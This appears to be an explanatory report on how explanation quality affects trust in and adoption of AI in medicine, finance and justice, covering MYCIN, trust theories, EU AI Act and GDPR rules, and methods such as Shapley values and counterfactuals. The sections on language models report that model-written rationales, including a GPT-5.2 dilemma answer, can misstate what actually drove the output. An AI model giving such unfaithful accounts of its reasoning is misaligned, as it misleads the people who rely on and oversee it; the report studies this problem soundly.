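# How explanation quality affects trust in AI and its adoption in medicine, finance and justice

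## What trust, reliability, accountability and explanation mean

Hospitals, banks and courts use AI systems to help diagnose disease, decide who gets credit and estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. These are high-risk domains, meaning fields in which a wrong decision can seriously harm a person's health, money, liberty or rights. Many of the systems are statistical models too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. Explainable AI, a branch of computer science, develops ways to give a reason for each output, which may be a list of the inputs that mattered most, a comparison with past cases or a paragraph of ordinary prose. Advocates of such systems often say that people will accept them only if they are reliable, their outputs are explained and someone is answerable for the results. Experiments on whether good explanations lead to sensible use measure several different things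 under similar names.

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department examines a patient with a fever and a stiff neck. A program reads the laboratory results and lists bacterial meningitis as the top diagnosis, giving as its reason the many white cells and low glucose in the spinal fluid. The doctor's trust is her willingness to depend on the program, an attitude researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. The program's trustworthiness is whether it deserves that trust, which depends on how well it works and how the vendor and the hospital run it. The doctor relies on the program if she starts antibiotics because of its output, regardless of how much trust she reports. Adoption covers the hospital's purchase of the program, doctors' actual use of it and their continued use after the novelty has worn off, but not a doctor's statement in a survey that she would use it.

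Trust in a system and reliance on it often diverge. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A doctor on a night shift with no specialist to call might be in that position. She might also trust a program highly because it tends to agree with her, though agreement is no evidence that it is right. Researchers therefore use the term appropriate reliance when a person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice, and overreliance when the person follows wrong advice.

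### Reliability and accountability

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results in the conditions where it is used. Accountability means that an identified person or body must justify a decision, can be challenged on it and faces consequences for it.

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, had shown considerable reliability before anyone had settled who would be accountable for its advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the program, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease and several less senior prescribers. Eight outside specialists rated all the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions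 acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists. Ten cases is a small test, though the team reported that several hundred other cases had confirmed the program's competence. Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN was reliable but left its legal implications open.

A system can also be accountable without being reliable. A bank can appoint an officer who signs every credit refusal, hears every appeal and pays compensation for mistakes, even if the scoring model behind the refusals is wrong a third of the time.

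Explanation is more directly related to accountability than to reliability. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by MYCIN's developers, argued that doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do and so must understand why a consultant's recommendation is appropriate. A doctor cannot justify giving a drug just by saying that the computer recommended it.

### The chain from explanation to decision

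The common claim is that a better explanation makes a system seem more credible, credibility raises trust, trust raises use, and use improves decisions. The same MYCIN group made an early version of this claim, arguing that people who see how a program reaches its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust it on new ones.

MYCIN stored its knowledge as if-then rules and explained its reasoning by translating them into English. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) shows a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays the rule it is trying to apply: the organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so if the patient caught it outside hospital, there is strong evidence that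 it belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displays the larger goal that this conclusion serves, and typing HOW displays the grounds for an earlier conclusion. The paper opens with the claim that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

Evidence for the claim came later, from a questionnaire. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians at or near Stanford to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42. The demand that it never make an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. From this and the other answers, Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

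The survey does not support so strong a conclusion. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a mailing that 41% of recipients answered. Nobody in the study accepted or rejected a working system. The item about diagnosis was also about perfect accuracy, which no doctor expects from a colleague either, so its low score does not mean that physicians would trade accuracy for explanation. Teach and Shortliffe advised designers to make explanations "understandable and persuasive", but an explanation can be both and still misdescribe what the program did.

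MYCIN explained itself and performed well, but doctors never used it routinely, so its history gives little support to the idea that explanation leads to trust and then to adoption. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, gives the reasons. Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult the program, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and a full session could have taken between 30 minutes and an hour. The developers also admitted that they had relied on intuition and could not prove explanations made a difference without a controlled study in a clinic.

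In that case the link between trust and use failed, but any of the links can fail. A truthful explanation may show that a model relied on something irrelevant, which should make a careful reader find the model less credible. A sound explanation may also seem wrong to its reader. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, a 2025 paper on design principles for explanatory AI, notes that people can understand an explanation and still find it implausible at first because it contradicts what they believed. A doctor may think a program competent but not trust it because she suspects the hospital bought it to save on staff. Use improves decisions only where the advice is better than what people would have decided without it, or where they can tell which advice to reject. An experiment that finds higher trust scores after an explanation has tested only the early links.

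### Two theories of trust

Most work on trust in AI borrows its vocabulary from two papers. One of them, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), comes from organisational research. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will perform an action that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Perceived trustworthiness, in this model, depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Because ability is specific to a domain, the paper argues that asking whether someone is trusted requires specifying what they are trusted to do.

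In their model, trust carries no risk until a person acts on it. The person acts if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. Two doctors who trust the meningitis program equally may therefore behave differently because one has a sicker patient. A good outcome then raises the person's estimate of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity, and a bad one lowers it.

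Mayer and colleagues meant their account of trust to describe relations between people. Their definition applies to a party that seems to act with a will of its own. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather without trusting it. It is debatable whether software counts as such a party.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), apply the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or an automated system, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They replace ability, integrity and benevolence with three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended). An explanation of a single output mostly provides information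 about process, while a record of past accuracy provides information about performance. A doctor learns little from either about why the hospital installed the system. Lee and See observe that trust based on only one of the three can be fragile.

They also insist on separating beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A person may trust a system and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. MYCIN fits this description closely.

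Their account of appropriate trust is the most practical part for anyone introducing a system. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, which means relying on the system where it does not warrant it, and too little can lead to disuse, which means rejecting a capable system. Trust has good resolution when large differences in capability produce similarly large differences in trust. It has good specificity when it attaches to the right function at the right moment, so that a doctor might depend on the meningitis program for bacterial infections and check it closely for fungal ones. By this standard, an explanation that raises everyone's trust by the same amount is an improvement only if everyone trusted the system too little to begin with.

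### What makes an explanation good

Explanation quality has three parts. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. Usefulness is whether it helps the reader do the task. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls this actionability.

In the meningitis example, the model might have learned to respond mainly to whether somebody had ordered a spinal tap, because doctors in its training data ordered one chiefly for patients who looked very ill. The explanation on the doctor's screen would still cite white cells and glucose. It would be plausible, because it agrees with the textbooks, but unfaithful. It might still be useful, since it would send the doctor back to the laboratory results. But if the hospital started ordering spinal taps more freely, the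 program would begin to over-diagnose meningitis, and its explanations might look as sensible as before.

MYCIN had nearly the opposite problem, in that its explanations were faithful but could be uninformative. They were almost guaranteed to be faithful because the program displayed the rules it was running. Yet Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) noted that the rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, a drug from another antibiotic family, didn't explain that the two are combined because they reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Specialists already knew this, but a novice who asked why learned little from the answer, even though it was true.

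Language models widen the gap between plausible and faithful explanations because they write fluent reasons for almost anything. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test in which other models read a model's explanation and then tried to predict its behaviour. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between inaction, which would kill four men, and action, which would kill four women. It chose inaction, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. That sounds like a principle a decision-maker could be held to, but it led every predictor to the wrong answer. Explanations misled all the predictors in about 7% of cases for frontier models and about 15% for two small ones. On average, the explanations did improve prediction, so they carry real information, but the misleading ones look no different from the rest.

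Plausibility also depends on who is reading. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. Ratings from the general public are thus weak evidence of how clinicians will react.

A developer also cannot improve one property and count on the others to improve with it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined training methods meant to stop image models from using shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label by accident. Some methods made explanations more plausible without making them consistently more faithful, and one made models more robust to shortcuts while making their explanations less faithful. The paper also cautions that a faithful explanation may accurately describe a model that relies on the wrong evidence. Auditors need such explanations because they reveal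 the model's reliance on that evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation of doubtful faithfulness is worth showing. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also propose treating a language model's reasons as arguments for a person to weigh, even if they don't reflect how the model reached its output. These positions are compatible only when the reader can check the argument independently. A doctor can look up a white cell count given as a reason for a diagnosis, but a loan applicant told only that "overall credit profile" led to a refusal has nothing to check.

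Even faithfulness is less fixed than its definition suggests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines refusal notices generated by a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. It argues that anyone testing such notices must first choose what to compare, how to assess it and how to combine the results, and must be able to justify those choices. A vendor's claim that its explanations are faithful therefore means little unless the vendor says how it tested them.

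### Accepting too much and refusing too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite evidence against blaming such failures on trusting personalities. In one experiment, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%, so screening staff for a sceptical temperament may not help.

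Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people refuse good advice from a system, typically after seeing it make a mistake. Raees and Papangelis link it to the belief that the system's advice is inferior, and mention confidence in one's own ability as another reason people don't use a system. Lee and See report a similar case in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. The feedback loop in the model of Mayer and colleagues suggests how a single error could lead to aversion, since a bad outcome lowers the perceived ability of whoever gave the advice. That response is reasonable with a new colleague, but one more error should barely change the perceived ability of a program whose error rate over a thousand cases is known.

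Suppose the meningitis program is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor, working alone, in 80. If she stops using the program after its first visible error, she gets ten fewer diagnoses right per hundred. If she accepts everything it says, she gets 90 right, the same as the hospital would have got without her. She can exceed 90 only if she overrules the program in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right. An explanation helps her do that only if it looks different to her in the ten cases where the program is wrong than in the ninety where it is right.

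## Who needs an explanation and what the law requires

The doctor using the meningitis program needs an explanation that helps her spot the ten wrong diagnoses in a hundred. Her patient, the hospital that bought the program and the regulator who inspects it want other things from an explanation, so one that works for the doctor may be useless to them.

### The people who receive explanations

The professional making the decision has to judge whether to follow the AI's output in each case. An explanation that would expose a wrong output does not help her if she lacks the time to check it. A judge who consults a risk score must also give reasons for the sentence in his own name, so he needs an explanation he can turn into those reasons.

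The person a decision is about wants to know why it was made, whether the facts behind it are right and what to do next. Suppose a bank's records put a loan applicant's monthly income at €2,400 when it is really €4,200. She can spot the mistake and appeal only if the explanation mentions the recorded figure. She may still find a vague explanation polite and clear, so a survey of applicants' satisfaction with their explanations would not show that it kept her from finding the error.

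A hospital, bank or court service choosing a system needs to know whether, across thousands of cases, it works on the people the institution serves and relies on evidence the institution could defend in public. Explanations of single outputs help little with this, because a shortcut such as relying on the spinal-tap orders shows only across many cases. The explanations have failed the buyer if it discovers the shortcut only after errors have accumulated.

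Auditors and supervisors check whether a system does what its maker claims and whether it is lawful. They need faithful explanations, even if these are long, technical and embarrassing to the company. For example, if a credit model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, auditors need an explanation that reveals this, not one that mentions only income and debt. The company under inspection usually produces the explanations, so auditors also need enough access to test them.

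### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 both cover explanations across medicine, finance and justice. US law works sector by sector, through notices that lenders send to refused applicants, rules on medical devices and court rulings such as *State v. Loomis* on risk scores in sentencing.

The AI Act calls the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Its main duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's account of the 2026 amendments, and also helping judges research and interpret facts and law. A system can also be high-risk under Annex I, a list of product safety laws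 that includes the rules on medical devices. This applies if the system is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment of the product. Most high-risk diagnostic software qualifies under Annex I.

A provider can exempt a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment for the authorities. Systems that profile people, including credit scoring systems, can never be exempted. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted in August 2026 that the European Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft.

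### What providers and deployers must do

*Article 13*, reproduced on the legal website RGPD, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply complete, correct and comprehensible instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the Act, lists explanation techniques among the ways to meet several of these requirements. But the words "where applicable" suggest that a provider could sell a system that gives no reasons for individual outputs, as long as deployers can still interpret those outputs and use them appropriately.

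RGPD's *Article 14* requires providers to build the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. aai-institute's *Human Oversight* summarizes this part as a duty to keep overseers informed so that they understand the outputs and do not over-rely on them. But people who are aware of a bias may still not resist it. Article 14 contains no measure of whether doctors reject more wrong diagnoses when, for example, a provider puts a warning about over-reliance on every screen.

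Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital or bank must follow the system's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Authority is easy to neglect. If a junior loan officer needs a manager's signature to depart from a score but not to follow it, the officer may understand the explanation perfectly and still approve whatever the score recommends. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, deployers must also tell employees before introducing a high-risk system at work, and tell people when such a system is used in decisions about them.

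A deployer can become a provider without building a model. If a hospital turns a general-purpose chatbot into a triage tool for its emergency department, it takes on the provider's duties, including those on transparency and oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, specifies that the chatbot's original maker must then give the hospital technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The maker is exempt if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the hospital could have to make the model's output interpretable without the maker's help.

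The same amendments relaxed a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Supervisors can investigate AI systems in ways that a loan applicant who suspects her explanation is untrue cannot by herself. Technical documentation must contain what national authorities need to assess compliance, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through those authorities. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can order companies to explain their systems and give it access to them, and it can fine companies that supply incorrect or misleading information. Its powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

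### The right to an explanation under Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86*, a consolidated text from July 2026, gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on that person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

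The right to an explanation applies even when a human makes the final decision, as doctors, loan officers and judges usually do. But the deployer has to explain the decision, which is different from explaining the model. A bank could accurately report that an officer refused a loan because of a low score and short employment, without saying why the score was low. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for this right, and its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) states that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes them as a foundation for exercising one's rights. On that view, the bank's answer would be inadequate if the applicant wanted to dispute the score.

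The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, and it does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published a commentary arguing that the right may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. The most striking gap is in medicine. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient whose doctor relied on diagnostic software regulated as a medical device has no claim under it unless the software also has a listed use, such as emergency triage. The patient may still have rights under national rules on informed consent.

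### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and set 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The duties will therefore generally apply to banks and courts eight months before they apply to hospitals for their diagnostic devices.

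If a provider put a model on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once someone significantly changes its design. A private bank could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring model indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For medical devices, the Commission can also limit duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where.

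The Official Journal of the European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The law presumes that a system that conforms to harmonised standards meets the corresponding requirements.

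Whether people can already use Article 86 is unclear. The amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general starting date of August 2026 unchanged, and the unofficial edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu dates *Article 86* to 2 August 2026. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. The exemption for older systems is also worded to cover the whole Act except its outright bans. Read literally, it would defeat any Article 86 request made before December 2027 about a system in Annex III.

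The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has received questions about Article 86. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes one set, from a dispute in Sofia. A telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that Article 86 covered its automatic calculation of fees. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that neither this case nor a second one could yet succeed under Article 86, and that both had problems besides timing. For now, applicants have a stronger legal basis in the GDPR.

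### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the law authorises it or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to learn that such a decision exists and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Criminal cases fall under a separate directive.

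The Court of Justice has made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had turned down a woman who had a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency told her the score and the general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The Court held that computing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise, the lender could have said that its employee made the decision, the agency could have said that the lender did, and neither would have owed the applicant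 an explanation of the score.

Under *SCHUFA*, the right to an explanation depends on how strongly a lender draws on the credit score. A credit agency can argue that loan officers do not draw strongly on the score if they depart from it in a third of cases, but that argument is very weak if they do so once in a thousand cases. The Court set no threshold, so a lender assessing whether the right applies should count how often its staff override the score, since who signs the refusal reveals little about how much they rely on it.

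### How intelligible an explanation must be

*SCHUFA* left open how much an organisation must explain, a question the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, the agency sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested very good credit, contradicting the assessment that had led to the refusal.

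The Vienna court hearing her case appointed an expert to say what information the agency had to give her. He listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also included a list of scores the agency had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

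The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used, so that they can contest the decision. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change.

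An auditor could use the formula and comparison scores on the expert's list to recalculate CK's rating, but most customers could do nothing with them. The Court's standard is more useful to customers, who could act on a sentence saying that two more years at the same address would have changed the result, though an auditor would want proof that it was true.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much, if anything, the person may see. It rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

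### What the law leaves open

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, but the Court set no test for this. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to determine if the decision rested on what the agency told her. The Court of Justice replied that people can check the accuracy of their personal data under another part of Article 15. That is a different matter, because CK's data could all be correct even if the agency's account of how it used them was false. She had reason to doubt the explanation only because the score she received conflicted with the refusal. If the agency had sent a low score with the same remark about equal weighting, the explanation would have looked consistent even if it were false.

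The law also does not require testing with users. Article 13 requires output that deployers can interpret, and Article 14 requires effective oversight, but neither requires providers to test how doctors or loan officers respond to wrong outputs with and without explanations. Under the GDPR, an authority or judge decides whether an explanation is intelligible, and either may understand it far more easily than the person who received it. Harmonised standards may eventually specify tests, and the Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 13, 14 and 26.

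According to EU Law Radar, another pending case, C-245/25, concerns whether the right in Article 86 is satisfied if an expert has verified the AI's result using professional skill and experience. If so, an affected person could receive an assurance that somebody competent looked at the output instead of reasons to examine. That assurance is only as reliable as the expert's ability to catch the system's mistakes, and automation bias is a reason to measure that ability before depending on it.

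Institutions therefore have to choose their own evidence, and what is suitable depends on the recipient.

| Recipient | Question | Main EU legal source | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional who decides | Should I follow this output in this case? | AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | An experiment with right and wrong outputs, counting how often users follow each |
| Person decided about | Why this result, is it correct, and how can I contest it? | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22; AI Act, Article 86 | A test of whether lay readers can find an error or a ground for appeal, and a check that the stated reasons match the model |
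| Institution that buys or uses the system | Does it work on our cases, using evidence we can defend? | AI Act, Articles 13 and 26 | Accuracy on the institution's own past cases, by group, with the inputs that drive results overall |
| Auditor or supervisor | Does the system do what the provider claims, and is it lawful? | AI Act, Articles 11, 75a and 77; GDPR, Article 58 | Documentation, and access to change inputs and compare the results with the explanations |

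## Choosing an explanation and testing it against the model

A bank can give an applicant several true explanations for the same refusal, each suggesting a different next step. Which explanation to give depends on what the person wants to know. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) describes software that starts from the user's question. If a clinician asks why a 60-year-old woman is likely to have diabetes, the software runs a method that weighs her features. If the clinician asks what would change the prediction, it searches for an edit to her record that would do so. For questions about comparable patients, it retrieves past cases.

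### Models that people can read

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, so it needs no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a points system that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

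An algorithm chose those items and points from data. Such algorithms look for the model with the lowest value of

error on past cases + λ × size of the model,

where size might be the number of rules and λ is the price of adding one. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A readable model shows how the system treats everyone. A defence lawyer can recompute a client's score by hand and see what the score leaves out. But readers may mistake the factors that earn points for causes. The point for youth reflects a pattern in past arrests, and that pattern depends partly on whom the police chose to arrest. Models made of rules can also be hard to read. Rudin notes that older algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

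### Feature attribution

When the model is too complicated to read, a bank can use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input pushed the output up or down. A common version uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it.

Suppose a credit model gives a reference applicant, with an average income and no missed payments, an approval probability of 0.60. Changing the two inputs gives these results:

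| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Low income | 0.50 | 0.20 |

An applicant with a low income and a missed payment gets 0.20, which is 0.40 below the reference. To divide that shortfall, the method starts from the reference applicant and changes one input at a time, in every possible order:

- If income changes first, the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.50, a change of −0.10. The missed payment then takes it from 0.50 to 0.20, a change of −0.30.
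- If the missed payment comes first, the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40, a change of −0.20. Low income then takes it from 0.40 to 0.20, another −0.20.

The Shapley value of each input is its average change over the two orders. For income that is (−0.10 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.15, and for the missed payment it is (−0.30 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.25. The two values add up to −0.40, the whole shortfall. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample.

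Shapley values show how much each input contributed to the difference between this applicant's result and the reference, so they depend on the reference. If the bank compares her with someone who also has a low income but has not missed a payment, income contributes nothing and the missed payment contributes −0.30. Shapley values are also averages, so they don't show how the inputs interact. Low income lowers the result by 0.10 if an applicant has a clean record and by 0.20 if she has missed a payment, but its Shapley value is the average, −0.15.

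Even a faithful attribution can confuse its reader. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that attribution methods often highlight variables that have no statistical relation to the outcome but that the model needs to perform at its best. For example, whether a loan applicant stated her income before or after tax may have nothing to do with repayment, but a model would need that information to use the income figure correctly. An applicant who saw "income stated before tax" among the reasons for her refusal would reasonably think the bank had made a mistake.

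### Counterfactual explanations

Now suppose the bank lends to anyone with an approval probability of at least 0.45. Without the missed payment, the applicant's probability would have been 0.50, and she would have got the loan. With an average income and the missed payment still on her record, her probability would have been 0.40, and the bank would have refused her. A counterfactual explanation would therefore be that she would have got the loan if she had not missed the payment.

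Both explanations are faithful, since they follow exactly from the numbers in the table, but they give her different guidance. The Shapley values attribute more than a third of her shortfall to income, so she might take a second job and reapply, and the bank would refuse her again. The Shapley values don't show that raising her income alone wouldn't be enough, because they don't depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, either change alone would have been enough, and with 0.55 she would have needed both. With either threshold, the Shapley values would still be −0.15 and −0.25.

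Software produces counterfactuals by searching for small changes to the input that reverse the decision. The search usually finds several, and the bank decides which to show. Some are useless as advice, because the applicant cannot undo a missed payment, only wait until it no longer counts, and a new job that raised her income would also mean less time with her employer, which the model may penalise. Rudin objects that which change is smallest differs from person to person, and that a counterfactual does not help anyone weigh facts missing from the database.

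### Saliency maps and similar cases

A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of an image with the most influence on a network's output. One way to make one is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The map shows which regions affect the output, but not how the network interprets them. In Rudin's example, a network's map of the evidence for labelling a photograph "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for labelling the same photograph "flute". A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a lung can't tell from the map whether the network has classified it as a tumour or a scar. Rudin complains that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label. A hospital can also ask the vendor for the map of the second most likely diagnosis. If the two maps look alike, neither explains why the system ranked the first diagnosis higher.

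Example-based explanations show past cases from the system's data that resemble the present one. The software chooses these cases using a measure of similarity, and the explanation misleads if the model does not use the same measure. For example, a bank could show a refused applicant three people of her age and occupation who defaulted, even though the model ignored age and occupation. The bank could also leave out similar people who repaid, so a fair display would include the closest cases with each outcome.

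Some networks avoid the first problem by making the comparison part of the calculation. Rudin describes a bird classifier that learns typical parts of each species, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and identifies a new bird by adding up scores for how closely its parts match these. The matches shown to the viewer are the ones that determined the answer, though the viewer may still not see why the network rates two patches of feathers as similar.

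### Written rationales and cited sources

A written rationale gives an argument for a model's output in ordinary language. A language model can write it before or after giving its answer, or can turn the results of another method into prose. The rationale misleads when its argument is sound but had no part in producing the output. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a review, concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself cannot ensure that the explanation is faithful. The review also describes an alternative in which one part of a system selects passages from the input and a second part produces its answer from those passages alone. Text outside the selection cannot affect the second part, but the reason for the selection stays hidden.

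Turning a tested explanation into prose can make it inaccurate. Chari and colleagues had a language model summarise the output of attribution and other methods, and 170 of the summaries scored 25% on a measure of faithfulness to the source material. Yet more than 90% of the 20 people in their user study said the system helped them build trust in the AI. A bank that has checked its Shapley values therefore still has to check the letter in which it describes them.

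Some systems search a collection of documents and cite what they find, which lets a doctor or lawyer check a claim against its source. A citation misleads if the document is real but doesn't support the sentence that cites it, or if the search missed a newer guideline that contradicts the document. A tester can open each source and look for the supporting passage. To find out whether a source influenced the answer, the tester can remove it from the collection and run the question again. If the system gives the same answer but cites a different source, it probably didn't need the first one. The first source may still be useful to a doctor, because she can read it and judge the claim by the evidence it contains.

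### Tests to run before anyone sees the explanation

The most direct test is to remove the inputs the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes more than it does after removing inputs ranked as unimportant. For the refused applicant, resetting the missed payment to its reference value raises the probability by 0.30, and resetting income raises it by 0.20. An explanation that ranked her postcode above both would be wrong if changing the postcode moved the probability by only 0.01.

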